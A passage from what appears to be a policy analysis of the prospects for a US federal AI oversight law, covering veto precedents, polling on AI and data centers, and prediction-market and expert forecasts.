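| Russia sanctions, 2017 | Trump: limited his power over foreign policy | 419–3 and 98–2 to pass | Trump signed |
| Defense authorization, 2021 | Trump: kept legal protections for online platforms | 322–87 and 81–13 to override | Became law over the veto |
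| Epstein files, 2025 | Trump: called the issue a Democratic hoax | 427–1 in the House to pass; no objection in the Senate | Trump signed |
| Colorado water pipeline, 2026 | Trump: cost to taxpayers | 248–177 in the House to override | Veto held |

The change of party control wasn't what defeated President Reagan on the 1987 clean water bill, although the circumstances look like a close parallel. Democrats had just won back the Senate, and Reagan, a Republican, was beginning his last two years in office. The previous Senate, which Republicans controlled, had passed an almost identical bill 96–0, but Reagan vetoed it in November 1986, after Congress adjourned. The new Congress passed the bill again in January, he vetoed it again, and both chambers overrode him in early February. The bill paid for sewage plants all over the country, so nearly every member could show voters a local benefit.

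Six weeks after that override, Reagan signed the industry-backed appliance efficiency bill he had vetoed the year before. This bill is the more encouraging precedent for an AI law because it imposed duties on companies instead of handing out money. The precedent would apply best if the main AI developers lobbied Congress together for one bill, which they haven't done.

**The Epstein files.** In 2025 Trump resisted for months a bill that would make the Justice Department release its files on Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender. Four House Republicans joined Democrats in signing a discharge petition. Trump and his allies pressed the four to withdraw, but on November 12 the petition reached 218 signatures, enough to force a vote. It then became clear that many more Republicans would support the bill, and on November 16 Trump told House Republicans to vote for it. The House passed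 it two days later, the Senate agreed without a recorded vote, and Trump signed it on November 19.

Trump gave in and backed the bill to release the Epstein files after he could no longer prevent an embarrassing defeat, and his support kept the vote from showing how many Republicans would have defied him. He could give in on an AI bill in the same way. But many of his supporters had demanded the Epstein files for years, and no major industry was lobbying to keep them secret. Signing the bill also left his own Justice Department in control of the release, and it missed the law's 30-day deadline for publishing everything. Trump's Commerce Department might be just as slow to carry out an AI law that relied on it.

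Bipartisan support can disappear quickly after a veto. Congress passed a bill for a Colorado water pipeline without recorded opposition, but after Trump vetoed it, only about 35 House Republicans voted to override him in January 2026. That many would be just enough for an override in the next House, if all 35 kept their seats and members were as willing to defy Trump over AI as over a water project. So a unanimous vote for an AI bill would be weaker evidence of a veto-proof majority than it looked, unless Trump had already made his opposition clear.

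Congress overrode Trump's veto of the 2021 defense bill three weeks before he left office. Lawmakers had passed a defense authorization every year for six decades, and many Republicans cared more about that record than about his objections. Democrats could try to use that commitment by attaching AI requirements to a defense or spending bill. They will have more say over what goes into those bills than they did in 2026. Trump would have to veto the whole bill to stop the AI provisions. But Republicans could blame Democrats for holding up military pay, and the sponsors might drop the provisions before it came to a veto.

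Congress could most easily pass an oversight law by writing one the president is willing to sign. He still opposed regulation in September, according to Roll Call, but by December his own task force was setting dates for companies to hire outside auditors. A short bill requiring companies to meet those dates would be a much smaller concession for him than the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release. He could present the short bill as his own achievement, and it would still count as an oversight law.

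Democrats could also offer Trump preemption, since he has repeatedly tried to block state AI laws. With 56 senators, they may be able to end a filibuster without it by winning over Republicans such as Hawley, whose bill has no preemption clause. But they might still need to give up some state power to get Trump's signature. The Democrats most committed to strong state laws would then have to decide whether a weaker federal law was worth having two years earlier.

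### What would the 2028 election change?

That decision depends partly on what Democrats expect from the next president. Suppose they value a modest law at 6 points and a strong one at 10, and think waiting gives them a 50% chance of passing the strong one in 2029. Waiting is then worth 5 points, so they should accept the modest law. If the chance is 70%, waiting is worth 7 points, so they should hold out. Waiting would also mean two years without any federal duties, a drawback that could be large if AI keeps improving at its present speed. And Democrats would give up less by accepting the modest law if it left Congress and the states free to add to it later.

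Republicans face the opposite calculation. A senator who expects a Democratic president in 2029 has a reason to settle while Trump can still insist on limits to state law, but one who expects another Republican can more easily wait. Companies that fear a stricter bill also have a reason to settle while Trump is in office.

Both parties will also be thinking about voters. Hickenlooper called the next Congress a "two-year audition" before the presidential election and named AI safety as one of three things Democrats should deliver. A signed law would help Democrats make their case to voters, but so would a popular bill that Trump had vetoed, so Democratic leaders might send him a bill he is sure to reject. Republicans hold Senate seats that are up in 2028 in competitive states, including North Carolina and Wisconsin, and may not want to defend a veto there. Trump cannot run again, and Republicans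 looking for his successor may become more willing to disagree with him as his term runs out.

These incentives make 2027 a better year than 2028 for a negotiated law. By early 2028 the presidential primaries will have begun, and senators who are running will be competing for attention. A serious accident could still force a deal in an election year, as thalidomide and WorldCom did in midterm years.

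If no law passes by January 2029, its supporters will be able to build on work already done. George H. W. Bush twice vetoed a bill giving workers unpaid family and medical leave, and Bill Clinton signed one 16 days after taking office in 1993. Similarly, George W. Bush blocked a children's health insurance bill in 2007, and Barack Obama signed a version 15 days into his presidency. In both cases, Democrats controlled Congress before and after the election and had already settled most of their disagreements. If the Congress that begins in 2027 passes an AI bill and Trump vetoes it, the bill's chances in early 2029 would be much better than if Democrats had never agreed on a text.

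A Democratic president with a Democratic Congress would still face the filibuster. To get the 60 votes needed to end one without Republicans, the party would need a net gain of four Senate seats in 2028. Otherwise, nearly all its senators would have to agree to change the rules. Even 60 seats might not be enough. Democrats held as many as 60 in 2009 and 2010, along with the House and the presidency, but the Senate never voted on the climate bill or on the House's oil-drilling safety bill. Senators from oil and coal states had local reasons to object. AI companies employ fewer people in fewer states than those industries do, though data centers are spreading.

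A Republican victory in 2028 would not rule out a law either. Hawley and Cruz disagree about AI almost as much as either disagrees with some Democrats, and a Republican president who shared Hawley's views might sign a stronger bill than a Democrat who worried about losing to China. Republican senators would also find it easier to vote for a law that their own president requested. The candidates' specific promises about testing, release and state law will therefore be a better guide than their party to what the Congress that begins in 2029 will do.

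## Can public opinion force a vote?

Most Americans want the government to regulate AI, but few name AI as the issue that matters most to them. Political scientists call the importance people attach to an issue its salience. A voter who favors safety testing but chooses candidates by their plans for lowering prices won't vote against a member of Congress for blocking a testing bill.

### How many people want rules?

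Gallup asked 3,128 adults one of the clearest questions about AI rules in April and May 2025, in a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with technological competition with China. People could choose to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules, 9% chose speed, and the rest were unsure. Among Democrats, 88% chose the rules, as did 79% of Republicans and 79% of independents.

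In August 2024 the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 adults whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Fifty-eight percent said not far enough and 21% said too far. Pew's 58% is lower than Gallup's figure, but the two don't necessarily conflict, because someone could want regulation and still trust the government to provide enough of it.

General unease about AI has grown too. Pew found that 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in 2021. By June 2026 that share was 52%, and only 9% were more excited than concerned. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites these figures and adds that concern among adults under 35 rose from 40% in 2024 to 55% in 2026.

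In 2025 Pew found almost no difference between the parties on this question. By September 2026 it reported that Democrats had become more worried than Republicans about AI and its effect on jobs. A bill will need at least four Republican senators to end a filibuster, but if that gap widens, Republican members will hear less about AI from their own voters.

### How much does the wording matter?

Fewer people support AI rules when the rules would mean giving up more. In the Gallup survey, 97% agreed that there should be rules for AI safety and security, but 80% wanted them even if that meant slower development. The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in AI development since 2023, surveyed 2,000 adults in the fall of 2025. Sixty-four percent thought developers should not build superhuman AI until they had proved it safe, or should never build it. The two surveys had different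 samples and subjects, so comparing them is not a controlled test of wording. Still, the 97% figure does not show support for a pause.

Pollsters can also make the downside of slowing AI sound small. In a 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. Few people want companies to get things wrong, and a delayed breakthrough is a vague loss. Asking whether people would accept slower economic growth or lost jobs would be a harder test of their support.

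When Gallup asked people to choose between safety rules and faster AI development, it did not mention China. In the same survey, 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, which means many people wanted both safety rules and a lead. President Trump and Mike Johnson have argued that strict regulation would help China catch up. If voters came to believe that, support would probably fall most for a pause and least for incident reports, because they hardly slow a company down.

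Groups that commission polls choose questions that suit them. The Center for American Progress (2026), a liberal think tank, asked about a proposal to make AI companies pay the full cost of powering their data centers, and 69.7% supported it. The description promised that new data centers "would not raise electricity prices for Americans" and included no opposing argument. But it also attributed the idea to "some Democrats", which probably lowered Republican support. Among 2024 voters, 97% of Kamala Harris's supporters and 42% of Trump's backed the proposal. The wording may therefore have raised support in some ways and lowered it in others.

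Morning Consult's *Voter Attitudes on AI Headed into 2026* (2025), a poll of 1,800 registered voters conducted for a manufacturing group, found that 73% thought data center projects should maximize job growth by using American-made materials. This result doesn't show how many would accept higher construction costs to get the jobs.

A sponsored poll can be accurate and still mislead people about AI safety. Climate Power, an environmental advocacy group, publicized an exit poll that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage among battleground voters on AI data centers (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center*, 2026). In July, Pew's *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. Both results could be right, because voters may trust Democrats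 to resist data centers without knowing what either party would do about the models that run in them.

### Did AI decide anyone's vote?

In NBC's exit poll of the November 2026 elections, 56% of voters called AI data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and 87% called them a factor of some kind (DCD, *NBC exit poll*, 2026). But in an NBC poll in October, 3% of respondents chose AI data centers as the most important issue facing the country (Reason, *It was a data center election after all*, 2026). After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal found that AI ranked last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026).

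These numbers are consistent because people who rate issues one at a time can call as many of them important as they like. Suppose 100 voters rate five issues, and each voter calls three of them major factors. That makes 300 "major factor" ratings, or an average of 60 per issue. If the same voters must each pick only one issue, an average of 20 voters will pick each issue.

In July, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 1,793 adults to name, in their own words, the one issue they would most like to hear their local candidates for Congress talk about. Of these, 27% named an economic issue, 2% named technology or AI, and another 27% gave no answer or didn't know. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), which an advocacy group commissioned, had people compare issues with each other in March. AI ranked 30th of 40, though it was rising faster than any other issue.

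| Poll | What people had to do | Result for AI or data centers |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll, November 2026 (DCD) | Rate data centers as a factor in their vote | 56% crucial or major |
| Blue Rose Research, March 2026 | Compare issues with each other | 30th of 40 |
| NBC, October 2026 (Reason) | Pick the country's most important issue | 3% |
| Pew Research Center, July 2026 | Name one issue for candidates to discuss | 2% |
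| Cygnal, November 2026 (Mills) | Identify what drove their vote | 1% |

The 2% may be slightly too low. Pew gave a separate group a list of issues, and 47% picked the economy, compared with 27% of those who answered in their own words. AI was not on the list, but if it had been, more than 2% would probably have chosen it. Pew also finished its survey on July 12, before the public learned of the break-in at Hugging Face. But the NBC poll in October came after the break-in and Jacob Coxon's resignation, and AI data centers still reached only 3%.

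Hearing about AI doesn't make people vote on it either. In June, 48% of 1,033 registered voters told Narrative Strategies (2026) that they had recently seen, read or heard a lot about AI, compared with 36% for health care costs. But in Pew's survey a month later, about twice as many people named health care as named AI.

### Were voters angry about AI or about data centers?

Hickok and Rotenberg write that more than half of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor. DCD, Reason and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) all describe the subject as "AI data centers". Adding "and" turns a result about buildings into one about the whole technology. A voter who had never thought about testing AI models could truthfully call a planned data center nearby a major factor.

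The CBS report may not independently confirm NBC's figure. CBS News (2025) explained that the research company SSRS conducted the previous year's exit poll for ABC, the Associated Press, CBS, CNN, Fox News and NBC together. If the networks shared a poll again in 2026, both reports come from the same interviews.

Opposition to data centers rose from 49% early in 2026 to 61% in the summer, according to Annenberg polls cited in PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*. A University of Massachusetts survey of 1,000 adults in August found that 65% opposed data centers in their communities, including 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), by the survey's researchers, reports that when people were asked why, 28% mentioned the environment and 15% mentioned quality-of-life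 concerns such as noise. According to *Reason* magazine, the main worry is electricity prices. A law requiring developers to test their models would not address any of these complaints.

People with wider worries about AI may also be directing them at data centers. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, argued at a Newsweek event that anxiety about AI influenced how people saw the buildings. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard voters complain that the world was changing too fast and slipping out of their control (Mills reported both). If Persily is right, some of the anger at data centers could turn into support for safety rules. But jobs were a large part of the anxiety both men described, and safety rules wouldn't necessarily keep AI from replacing workers.

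Voters and candidates have mostly asked for local remedies. On November 3, opponents of data center development won 40 of 41 local ballot measures. In Texas, Senator-elect James Talarico wanted to end a state sales tax exemption for data centers, and Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa called for a moratorium until legislators could restrict them (Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). A member of Congress could please many of the same voters by voting to make AI companies pay for their own electricity, without supporting any rules on how those companies build models.

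Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated members of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster). The parties' averages were close on safety and regulation but far apart on data centers, at 3.64 for Republicans and 1.97 for Democrats. So data centers divide members of Congress the most, even though voters of both parties mostly agree about them. Sponsors who tied a safety bill to data centers might gain public attention but lose Republicans who would have supported the safety rules alone.

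It is also unclear how many seats the issue changed. Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the next day were AI boosters. That would be evidence of an effect only if boosters were a smaller share of the Republicans who won. Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't, and suggests that Republicans had turned against data centers too, so Democrats had less of a difference to advertise. Democrats in difficult races may also have been more willing to try the message.

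### When does opinion change policy?

Sociologist Paul Burstein reviewed 30 studies in *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003). Public opinion affected policy in about three-quarters of the cases tested, and the effect was stronger on issues the public cared about. Burstein warned that researchers mostly study those issues, so the average effect across all issues is probably smaller. AI regulation had broad public support in 2026, but the public cared about it much less than about the issues where Burstein found the strongest effect.

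In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page took 1,779 survey questions about proposed federal policies from 1981 to 2002 and checked whether the government adopted each policy within four years. Once they accounted for the views of affluent people and organized interest groups, the views of average citizens had almost no separate effect on adoption. Even when 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43% of the time.

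The main criticism is that rich and middle-income Americans usually want the same things, which makes it hard to tell whose views mattered. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90% of the policies in the same data. The rich got their way on 53% of the 185 policies where the majorities disagreed.

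That criticism weakens the claim that only the rich influence policy. It has less effect on the 43% figure, which reflects how easily a determined minority can block change in the American system. But the figure isn't a forecast for AI, because it averages over very different policies and Gallup's question didn't describe a specific bill.

In early 2013 about nine in ten Americans supported background checks on all gun buyers, but the Manchin–Toomey bill fell six votes short in the Senate. Soon afterward, only 65% told Gallup that the Senate should have passed the measure. Pew found that 47% were angry or disappointed at the result and 39% were happy or relieved.

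Support shrank again when people voted on actual laws. In 2016 Maine voters rejected wider background checks, with 48% in favor, and Nevada voters approved them with just over 50%. By then opponents had campaigned on the details, and people were voting on a specific text. An 80% majority for AI rules could shrink the same way once companies started advertising against a bill.

Opponents of gun control also cared more. Pew found in 2013 that people who put gun rights first were several times as likely as people who put gun control first to have given money to a group working on the issue. A senator could reasonably expect to lose more votes by supporting the bill than by opposing it.

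The organized opposition to AI oversight consists mainly of companies and wealthy donors. Few voters would abandon a senator for supporting safety tests, whereas some gun owners vote specifically to protect their gun rights. Voting for an AI bill is therefore less risky for a senator than voting for background checks was. But voting against it is also fairly safe while so few people choose candidates based on the issue.

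### What can opinion do for a bill?

Public opinion has already helped put AI on the agenda. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, told Politico that AI was one of the top issues, if not the top one, among voters in his district, and cited this as a reason to create a House select committee on AI. LaCasse reports that the committee would have subpoena power and that Hakeem Jeffries was open to it. Foster acted on what he heard from voters, even though those who talk to a congressman about AI are not a random sample.

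Politicians can also respond before voters punish anyone. Mamo noted that the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania both became more skeptical of data centers as the election approached. Senators might similarly change their positions on AI safety if they feared it would matter in 2028.

That fear depends on voters knowing where each senator stands. Hickok and Rotenberg blame part of Congress's earlier failure on Chuck Schumer's nine closed AI forums, which produced no full public record. Senate Democrats reelected Schumer as their leader on December 1. Once they take the majority in January, he can call a recorded vote on cloture, and every Republican who votes no will have to defend it. Forcing a vote should be easier than getting four Republicans to vote yes. President Trump, who can't run again, has less reason than they do to worry about the next election.

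The most attentive voters may reward a party more for a failed vote than for a compromise. Pew asked supporters of each party whether a candidate should seek common ground or push hard for the party's policies, even if that made it harder to get things done. Democratic voters preferred pushing hard by 52% to 48%, and Republican voters by 58% to 41%. In both parties, people who preferred pushing hard cared more about who won Congress than those who preferred common ground. Democratic leaders could satisfy such voters in their own party with a strong AI bill that Republicans then filibuster.

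The polls also don't show which bill the public wants. The 80% who preferred safety rules to speed could support John Kennedy's kill switch, the FRONTIER Act's audits or the MONITOR Act's approval before release. Few of them are likely to have a view on whether federal law should override California's. Committee chairs and negotiators will settle those questions. They could pass a mild law and tell voters that they had regulated AI, which would reduce public pressure for a stronger law.

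## What do prediction markets and experts say, and how far can they be trusted?

Even a mild law would settle several bets on AI regulation. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 28 cents implies a chance of about 28%. Polymarket and Kalshi use real money, while Manifold uses play money. Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative instead ask people for probabilities and combine the answers.

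Between October 2025 and July 2026, forecasts put the chance of federal action on AI by the end of 2026 at anywhere from 9% to 43%, largely because the questions concern very different actions. Most of the forecasts are also based on little money or few forecasters. Only three of the questions extend beyond this Congress, and none gives a usable estimate of whether an oversight law will pass.

### The forecasts

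Forecasters who doubted that Congress would act in 2025 were right. At the end of the year, the crowd at the RAND Forecasting Initiative gave a 1% chance to a law that substantively regulated AI. Its estimate was also 1% in July, according to the initiative's *Forecasted Questions*. Polymarket's 2025 contract resolved No after about $129,000 of trading, according to *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025?* from Orrery, a site that tracks Polymarket. In the contract's last days, people were buying Yes for a tenth of a cent, according to Struct, another tracker. Manifold's *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025?* also resolved No, two weeks after the Senate struck the moratorium on state AI laws.

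Two real-money contracts cover 2026. The busier one, Polymarket's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*, was at 28% in mid-May. By June 3 it had fallen to 9% (ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?*). Kalshi's contract fell from 32% in mid-March (Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*) to 17% on June 3 (ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?*).

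The question with the most forecasters is Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, part of an annual contest connected with the blog Astral Codex Ten (ACX). Manifold lets people bet on the same outcome in a question with the same title. Two other Manifold questions, *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* and *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law*, end with this Congress.

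The three questions with later deadlines are Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power on the deployment* (2025), Manifold's *Will federal legislation pre-empt CA SB 53 by Nov 2028?* and Manifold's *Will a federal moratorium on ~all state level AI regulation*.

| Platform | Question | Deadline | Date of reading | Chance | Size | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Will a federal law substantively regulate AI? | Dec. 31, 2025 | At close | 1% | – | No |
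| Polymarket (Orrery, Struct) | U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025? | Dec. 31, 2025 | Last trades | 0.1% | $128,900 traded | No |
| Kalshi (Solflare) | Will AI regulation become law in 2026? | Jan. 1, 2027 | Mid-March 2026 | 32% | – | Open |
| Kalshi (ClearMarket) | Same | Jan. 1, 2027 | June 3, 2026 | 17% | $7,100 traded | Open |
| Polymarket | U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027? | Dec. 31, 2026 | Mid-May 2026 | 28% | $98,173 traded | Open |
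| Polymarket (ClearMarket) | Same | Dec. 31, 2026 | June 3, 2026 | 9% | $99,000 traded | Open |
| Manifold (duplicate) | ACX: AI safety statute or executive order in 2026? | Dec. 31, 2026 | January 2026 | 37% | 3 traders | Open |
| Manifold | Same | Dec. 31, 2026 | May 2026 or later | 26% | 34 traders | Open |
| Metaculus | Same | Dec. 31, 2026 | Late July 2026 | 21% | 820 forecasters | Open |
| Manifold | Federal AI preemption passes? | Jan. 3, 2027 | November 2025 | 38% | 6 traders | Open |
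| Manifold | Same | Jan. 3, 2027 | March 2026 | 24% | 13 traders | Open |
| Manifold | Restrictions on deepfakes of real people? | Before Jan. 3, 2027 | October 2025 | 43% | 21 traders across all options | Open |
| Manifold | Restrictions on models above a certain size or amount of compute? | Before Jan. 3, 2027 | October 2025 | 13% | Same | Open |
| Metaculus | Will the government have formal veto power over frontier AI deployment? | Dec. 31, 2027 | November 2025 | 10% | 72 forecasters | Open |
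| Manifold | Will federal legislation pre-empt CA SB 53? | November 2028 | October 2025 or later | 50% | 1 trader | Open |
| Manifold | Federal moratorium on nearly all state AI regulation? | Before 2030 | November 2025 or later | 34% | 5 traders | Open |

### Why do the numbers differ?

Each question resolves as Yes or No under written rules called resolution criteria. Polymarket's contract pays if a federal law contains any one of four provisions: a ban on creating or releasing specific AI systems, a limit on how developers train them, a limit on how people use them, or a requirement for human oversight. A law banning chatbots from one kind of customer service would be enough, although Polymarket's summary describes a "comprehensive AI safety bill".

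A law that required only incident reports would oversee frontier AI but contain none of Polymarket's four provisions, so an oversight law could pass without the contract paying. Because the contract could also pay without an oversight law, its price is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the chance that one passes.

Kalshi's *AILEGISLATION*, the official terms of its contract, covers products that use large language models. A law could settle the contract as Yes if it bans these products, limits their training or use, stops Americans from using foreign AI products, or stops American companies from selling theirs abroad. An export control aimed at Chinese customers could therefore qualify even if American developers remained free to release anything at home.

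A similar Robinhood contract, *AI regulation becomes federal law in 2025*, stayed open after President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, so traders could tell that the law did not count.

The ACX question is the closest in subject to an oversight law. It resolves yes if a private company becomes subject to at least one new safety requirement, such as a risk assessment, an evaluation or an incident report. The requirement must apply because of a model's general capabilities, not a particular use or audience. It can come from an executive order as well as a statute, so the 21% on Metaculus in late July is an upper limit on the chance those forecasters gave to a statute in 2026. If they thought an order and a statute were equally likely, and that at most one would happen, they gave a statute about a 10% chance.

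Manifold's preemption question would resolve Yes if Congress passed a law that overrode just a few state AI rules, even if it added no federal duties. It would resolve No if Congress passed a strict law that left stronger state rules in place, as the revised FRONTIER Act would. Supporters of oversight and traders who bet on preemption could therefore want opposite outcomes.

Traders' odds depend heavily on what a law would regulate. In October 2025, traders forecasting several kinds of AI regulation gave limits on deepfakes a 43% chance of passing in this Congress, and limits on models above a certain size or computing power a 13% chance. A forecast for "AI regulation" in general would have mostly reflected the odds of deepfake limits.

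**Deadlines.** "Before 2027" in the Polymarket contract means by 11:59 p.m. Eastern time on December 31, 2026. A report that says the contract runs through 2027 wrongly treats traders' bets as a forecast about the new Democratic Congress. If Congress passed a bill in late December and Trump signed it on January 2, 2027, Manifold's preemption question could still end as Yes, but Polymarket's contract would already have expired.

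The Manifold question about California's SB 53 runs until November 2028, but its AI-written description gave the deadline as December 31, 2026. One trader bet No based on the wrong date and sold when the creator admitted the mistake.

Even when a prediction market has a clear deadline, traders can disagree about whether an event counts. By late 2025, traders had bet more than $59 million on whether Polymarket would launch its American platform by the end of the year. Polymarket then opened it quietly to a small group of testers, and traders disagreed about whether that was a launch, according to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025). The July FRONTIER Act could cause a similar dispute because it would let the Commerce Department suspend a dangerous model but would not itself forbid the release of any specific one.

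### How did the forecasts move during 2026?

The price of the ACX question on Manifold rose in response to a May 6 Bloomberg Law report that the White House was studying an order to vet new AI models before release. One trader noted that the price had risen about 12 points since the report, to 31%, and switched from No to Yes. The trader had asked a language model for an estimate and got 45%. The trader also cited a Senate bill on chatbot disclosures and age checks, but it probably would not count because the question's rules exclude requirements aimed at a particular audience.

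The order Trump signed on June 2 set up a voluntary framework. Metaculus lists this "watered down" order as one of the factors that lowered its forecast. It says one of the factors that raised the forecast was a late June report that the administration had asked OpenAI to stagger a release.

Polymarket's price fell much further, from 28% in mid-May to 9% on June 3. Obernolte and Trahan published their draft bill on June 4, so its text can't explain the fall. Traders may have decided that the order made Congress less likely to pass a law, or a few of them may have sold for other reasons.

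Prices should also drift down as a deadline approaches. If a law is equally likely to pass on any remaining day, Kalshi's 32% in mid-March would have shrunk to about 24% by June 3 without any news. It fell to 17%, so passing time explains about half of that drop, but only two points of Polymarket's 19-point drop. By the same arithmetic, Polymarket's 28% in mid-May would have shrunk to about 4% by December 5.

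The readings in the table end in July, so they don't show how traders responded to the September talks.

Traders did bet on another bill in the same Senate, the CLARITY Act, which would set rules for trading cryptocurrency. They put its chance of becoming law in 2026 at 82% in February but only 13% by September 1, according to CryptoDesk's *CLARITY Act Odds Collapse to 13% Ahead of the Sept 15 Vote* (2026). At that point Kalshi traders still saw a 91% chance that senators would vote on it before October. By October 10 its chance of becoming law had fallen to 5% (24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts the U.S. Clarity Act's odds of passage at just 5%* (2026)). A bill can have a scheduled Senate vote and still be unlikely to become law, and the AI negotiations never even produced a published text.

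The November election should have changed the prices of the 2026 contracts very little, because the new majorities take their seats after Polymarket's deadline. It may even have lowered the chance of a law in December, since Democrats could expect better terms in January. A contract running to January 2029 would have shown far better how much the election helped supporters of an AI law.

### Why can thin markets mislead?

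A market price is a good guide when many people with money at stake can correct it. Trading in Polymarket's AI contract has sometimes been thin, although Polymarket's page describes its traders as a "deep pool". On one day the price fell seven points, to 23 cents, on only about $151 of trading, according to Orrery. In mid-May, Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* showed a day with no trades and about $1,900 in standing offers to buy or sell. The bet on Polymarket's own launch had drawn about 600 times as much money as the AI contract.

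Trading conditions improved somewhat in June, when Struct's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* listed 597 traders and about $13,500 of liquidity. Kalshi's contract was less active, and ClearMarket recorded $31 of trading in 24 hours on June 3 and $7,100 in total. Kalshi lets one member hold a position of up to $25,000, so its limit doesn't explain the low trading.

Large election markets did better in 2026. *Prediction Markets on the Congressional Balance of Power Odds* (Chinn, 2026) notes that on the eve of the midterms, traders put the chance of a Democratic sweep of Congress at about 75%. *Victorious Democrats Vow to Rein in Prediction Markets* (Political Wire, 2026), quoting Politico, reports that prices on Kalshi and Polymarket pointed to the result well before many pundits did. This is some evidence that busy markets with a clear question can be trusted, but it gives little reason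 to trust a contract whose price can be moved seven points with $151.

Price differences persist partly because trading on them is risky. On June 3 a trader could have bought Yes on Polymarket for 9 cents and No on Kalshi for 83 cents. If both contracts had the same rules, the pair would have paid $1 whatever happened, for a sure profit of 8 cents before fees. But an export control could have caused Kalshi's contract to resolve Yes and Polymarket's to resolve No, and the trader would have lost all 92 cents.

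**Tied-up money.** Suppose a trader thought the true chance was 5% when the Polymarket price was 9%. Buying No cost 91 cents and would return 95 cents on average, a gain of 4.4% over seven months. A savings account paying 4% a year would return 2.3% over the same period with no risk. On a $500 bet, the trader could expect to earn about $10 more than from the savings account, which is hardly enough to justify the time spent reading the rules.

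Long deadlines make this worse. At 4% a year, 91 cents grows to $1.02 in three years, which is more than the $1 a winning share pays. On a market that pays no interest, even someone certain that no law would pass by 2029 would earn more by leaving the money in the bank. Low prices on distant events can therefore stay too high for years.

Economists have found that bettors tend to overpay for horses with little chance of winning, a pattern called the favorite–longshot bias. Low prices also attract people who want a cheap bet. In the last days of Polymarket's 2025 contract, Struct recorded one trader paying $1 for 1,000 Yes shares, and many others spending a few cents each. If the same bias affects the 2026 contracts, their prices overstate the chance of a law. The size of the effect is hard to judge, because a single ordinary trade can move these prices by more than the bias would.

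Forecasting sites that don't use real money avoid these costs but have trouble keeping estimates up to date. One RAND participant gave a 5% chance in July 2025 and had not changed it by early December, when far less time remained for a law to pass.

The Metaculus forecast on a federal veto over AI releases is out of date, which is its main problem. Forecasters put the chance at 10% in November 2025, before the FRONTIER Act, the break-in at Hugging Face and the Democratic victory. An oversight law could also require audits or incident reports without letting the government stop a release, so the chance of any oversight law by the end of 2027 could be well above the chance of a veto.

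The 50% market estimate for SB 53 contains almost no information, because the only recorded trader bought No because of the wrong deadline and then sold. The 34% estimate for a moratorium before 2030 comes from five traders, and a court ruling or executive action could resolve that question without a vote in Congress.

### What have experts and insiders predicted?

The largest group of experts thought comprehensive federal measures unlikely within five to ten years. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) surveyed 24 American specialists in AI technology and policy in early 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their views. The specialists rated mandatory audits and safety standards among the least promising approaches, and by the third round they considered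 most approaches less feasible than they had before.

The experts gave their answers more than a year before the study appeared in March 2026, so they could not have taken that summer's accidents into account. Their forecast concerns comprehensive measures, so Congress could pass a short law on incident reports in 2027 without contradicting it.

| Who | When | Prediction | Result by December 5, 2026 |
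|---|---|---|---|
| LawAI | Late 2025 | A moratorium on state laws is unlikely to get into the defense bill | Right |
| Carnegie Endowment (Singer) | December 2025 | Trump's order will most likely lead to a federal incident-reporting system | No deadline; no statute yet |
| Michael Kratsios | March 2026 | The parties can agree on an AI framework before the next Congress | Open, with four weeks left |
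| John Kennedy | September 16, 2026 | A broader AI bill is impossible before the midterms | Right |
| John Kennedy | September 16, 2026 | It is probably impossible in the lame duck session too | Open |
| Romanosky and colleagues' panel | Early 2025 | Comprehensive federal measures are unlikely within five to ten years | Open until 2030–2035 |

The Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* also considered whether Congress would trade preemption for federal regulation. It concluded that a deal was possible but that most likely nothing would come of the opportunity. That forecast has held for a year, but it had no end date. Scott Singer's prediction, in an expert discussion published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), also has no end date, so Singer could fairly claim to have been right even if Congress doesn't require incident reports until 2028.

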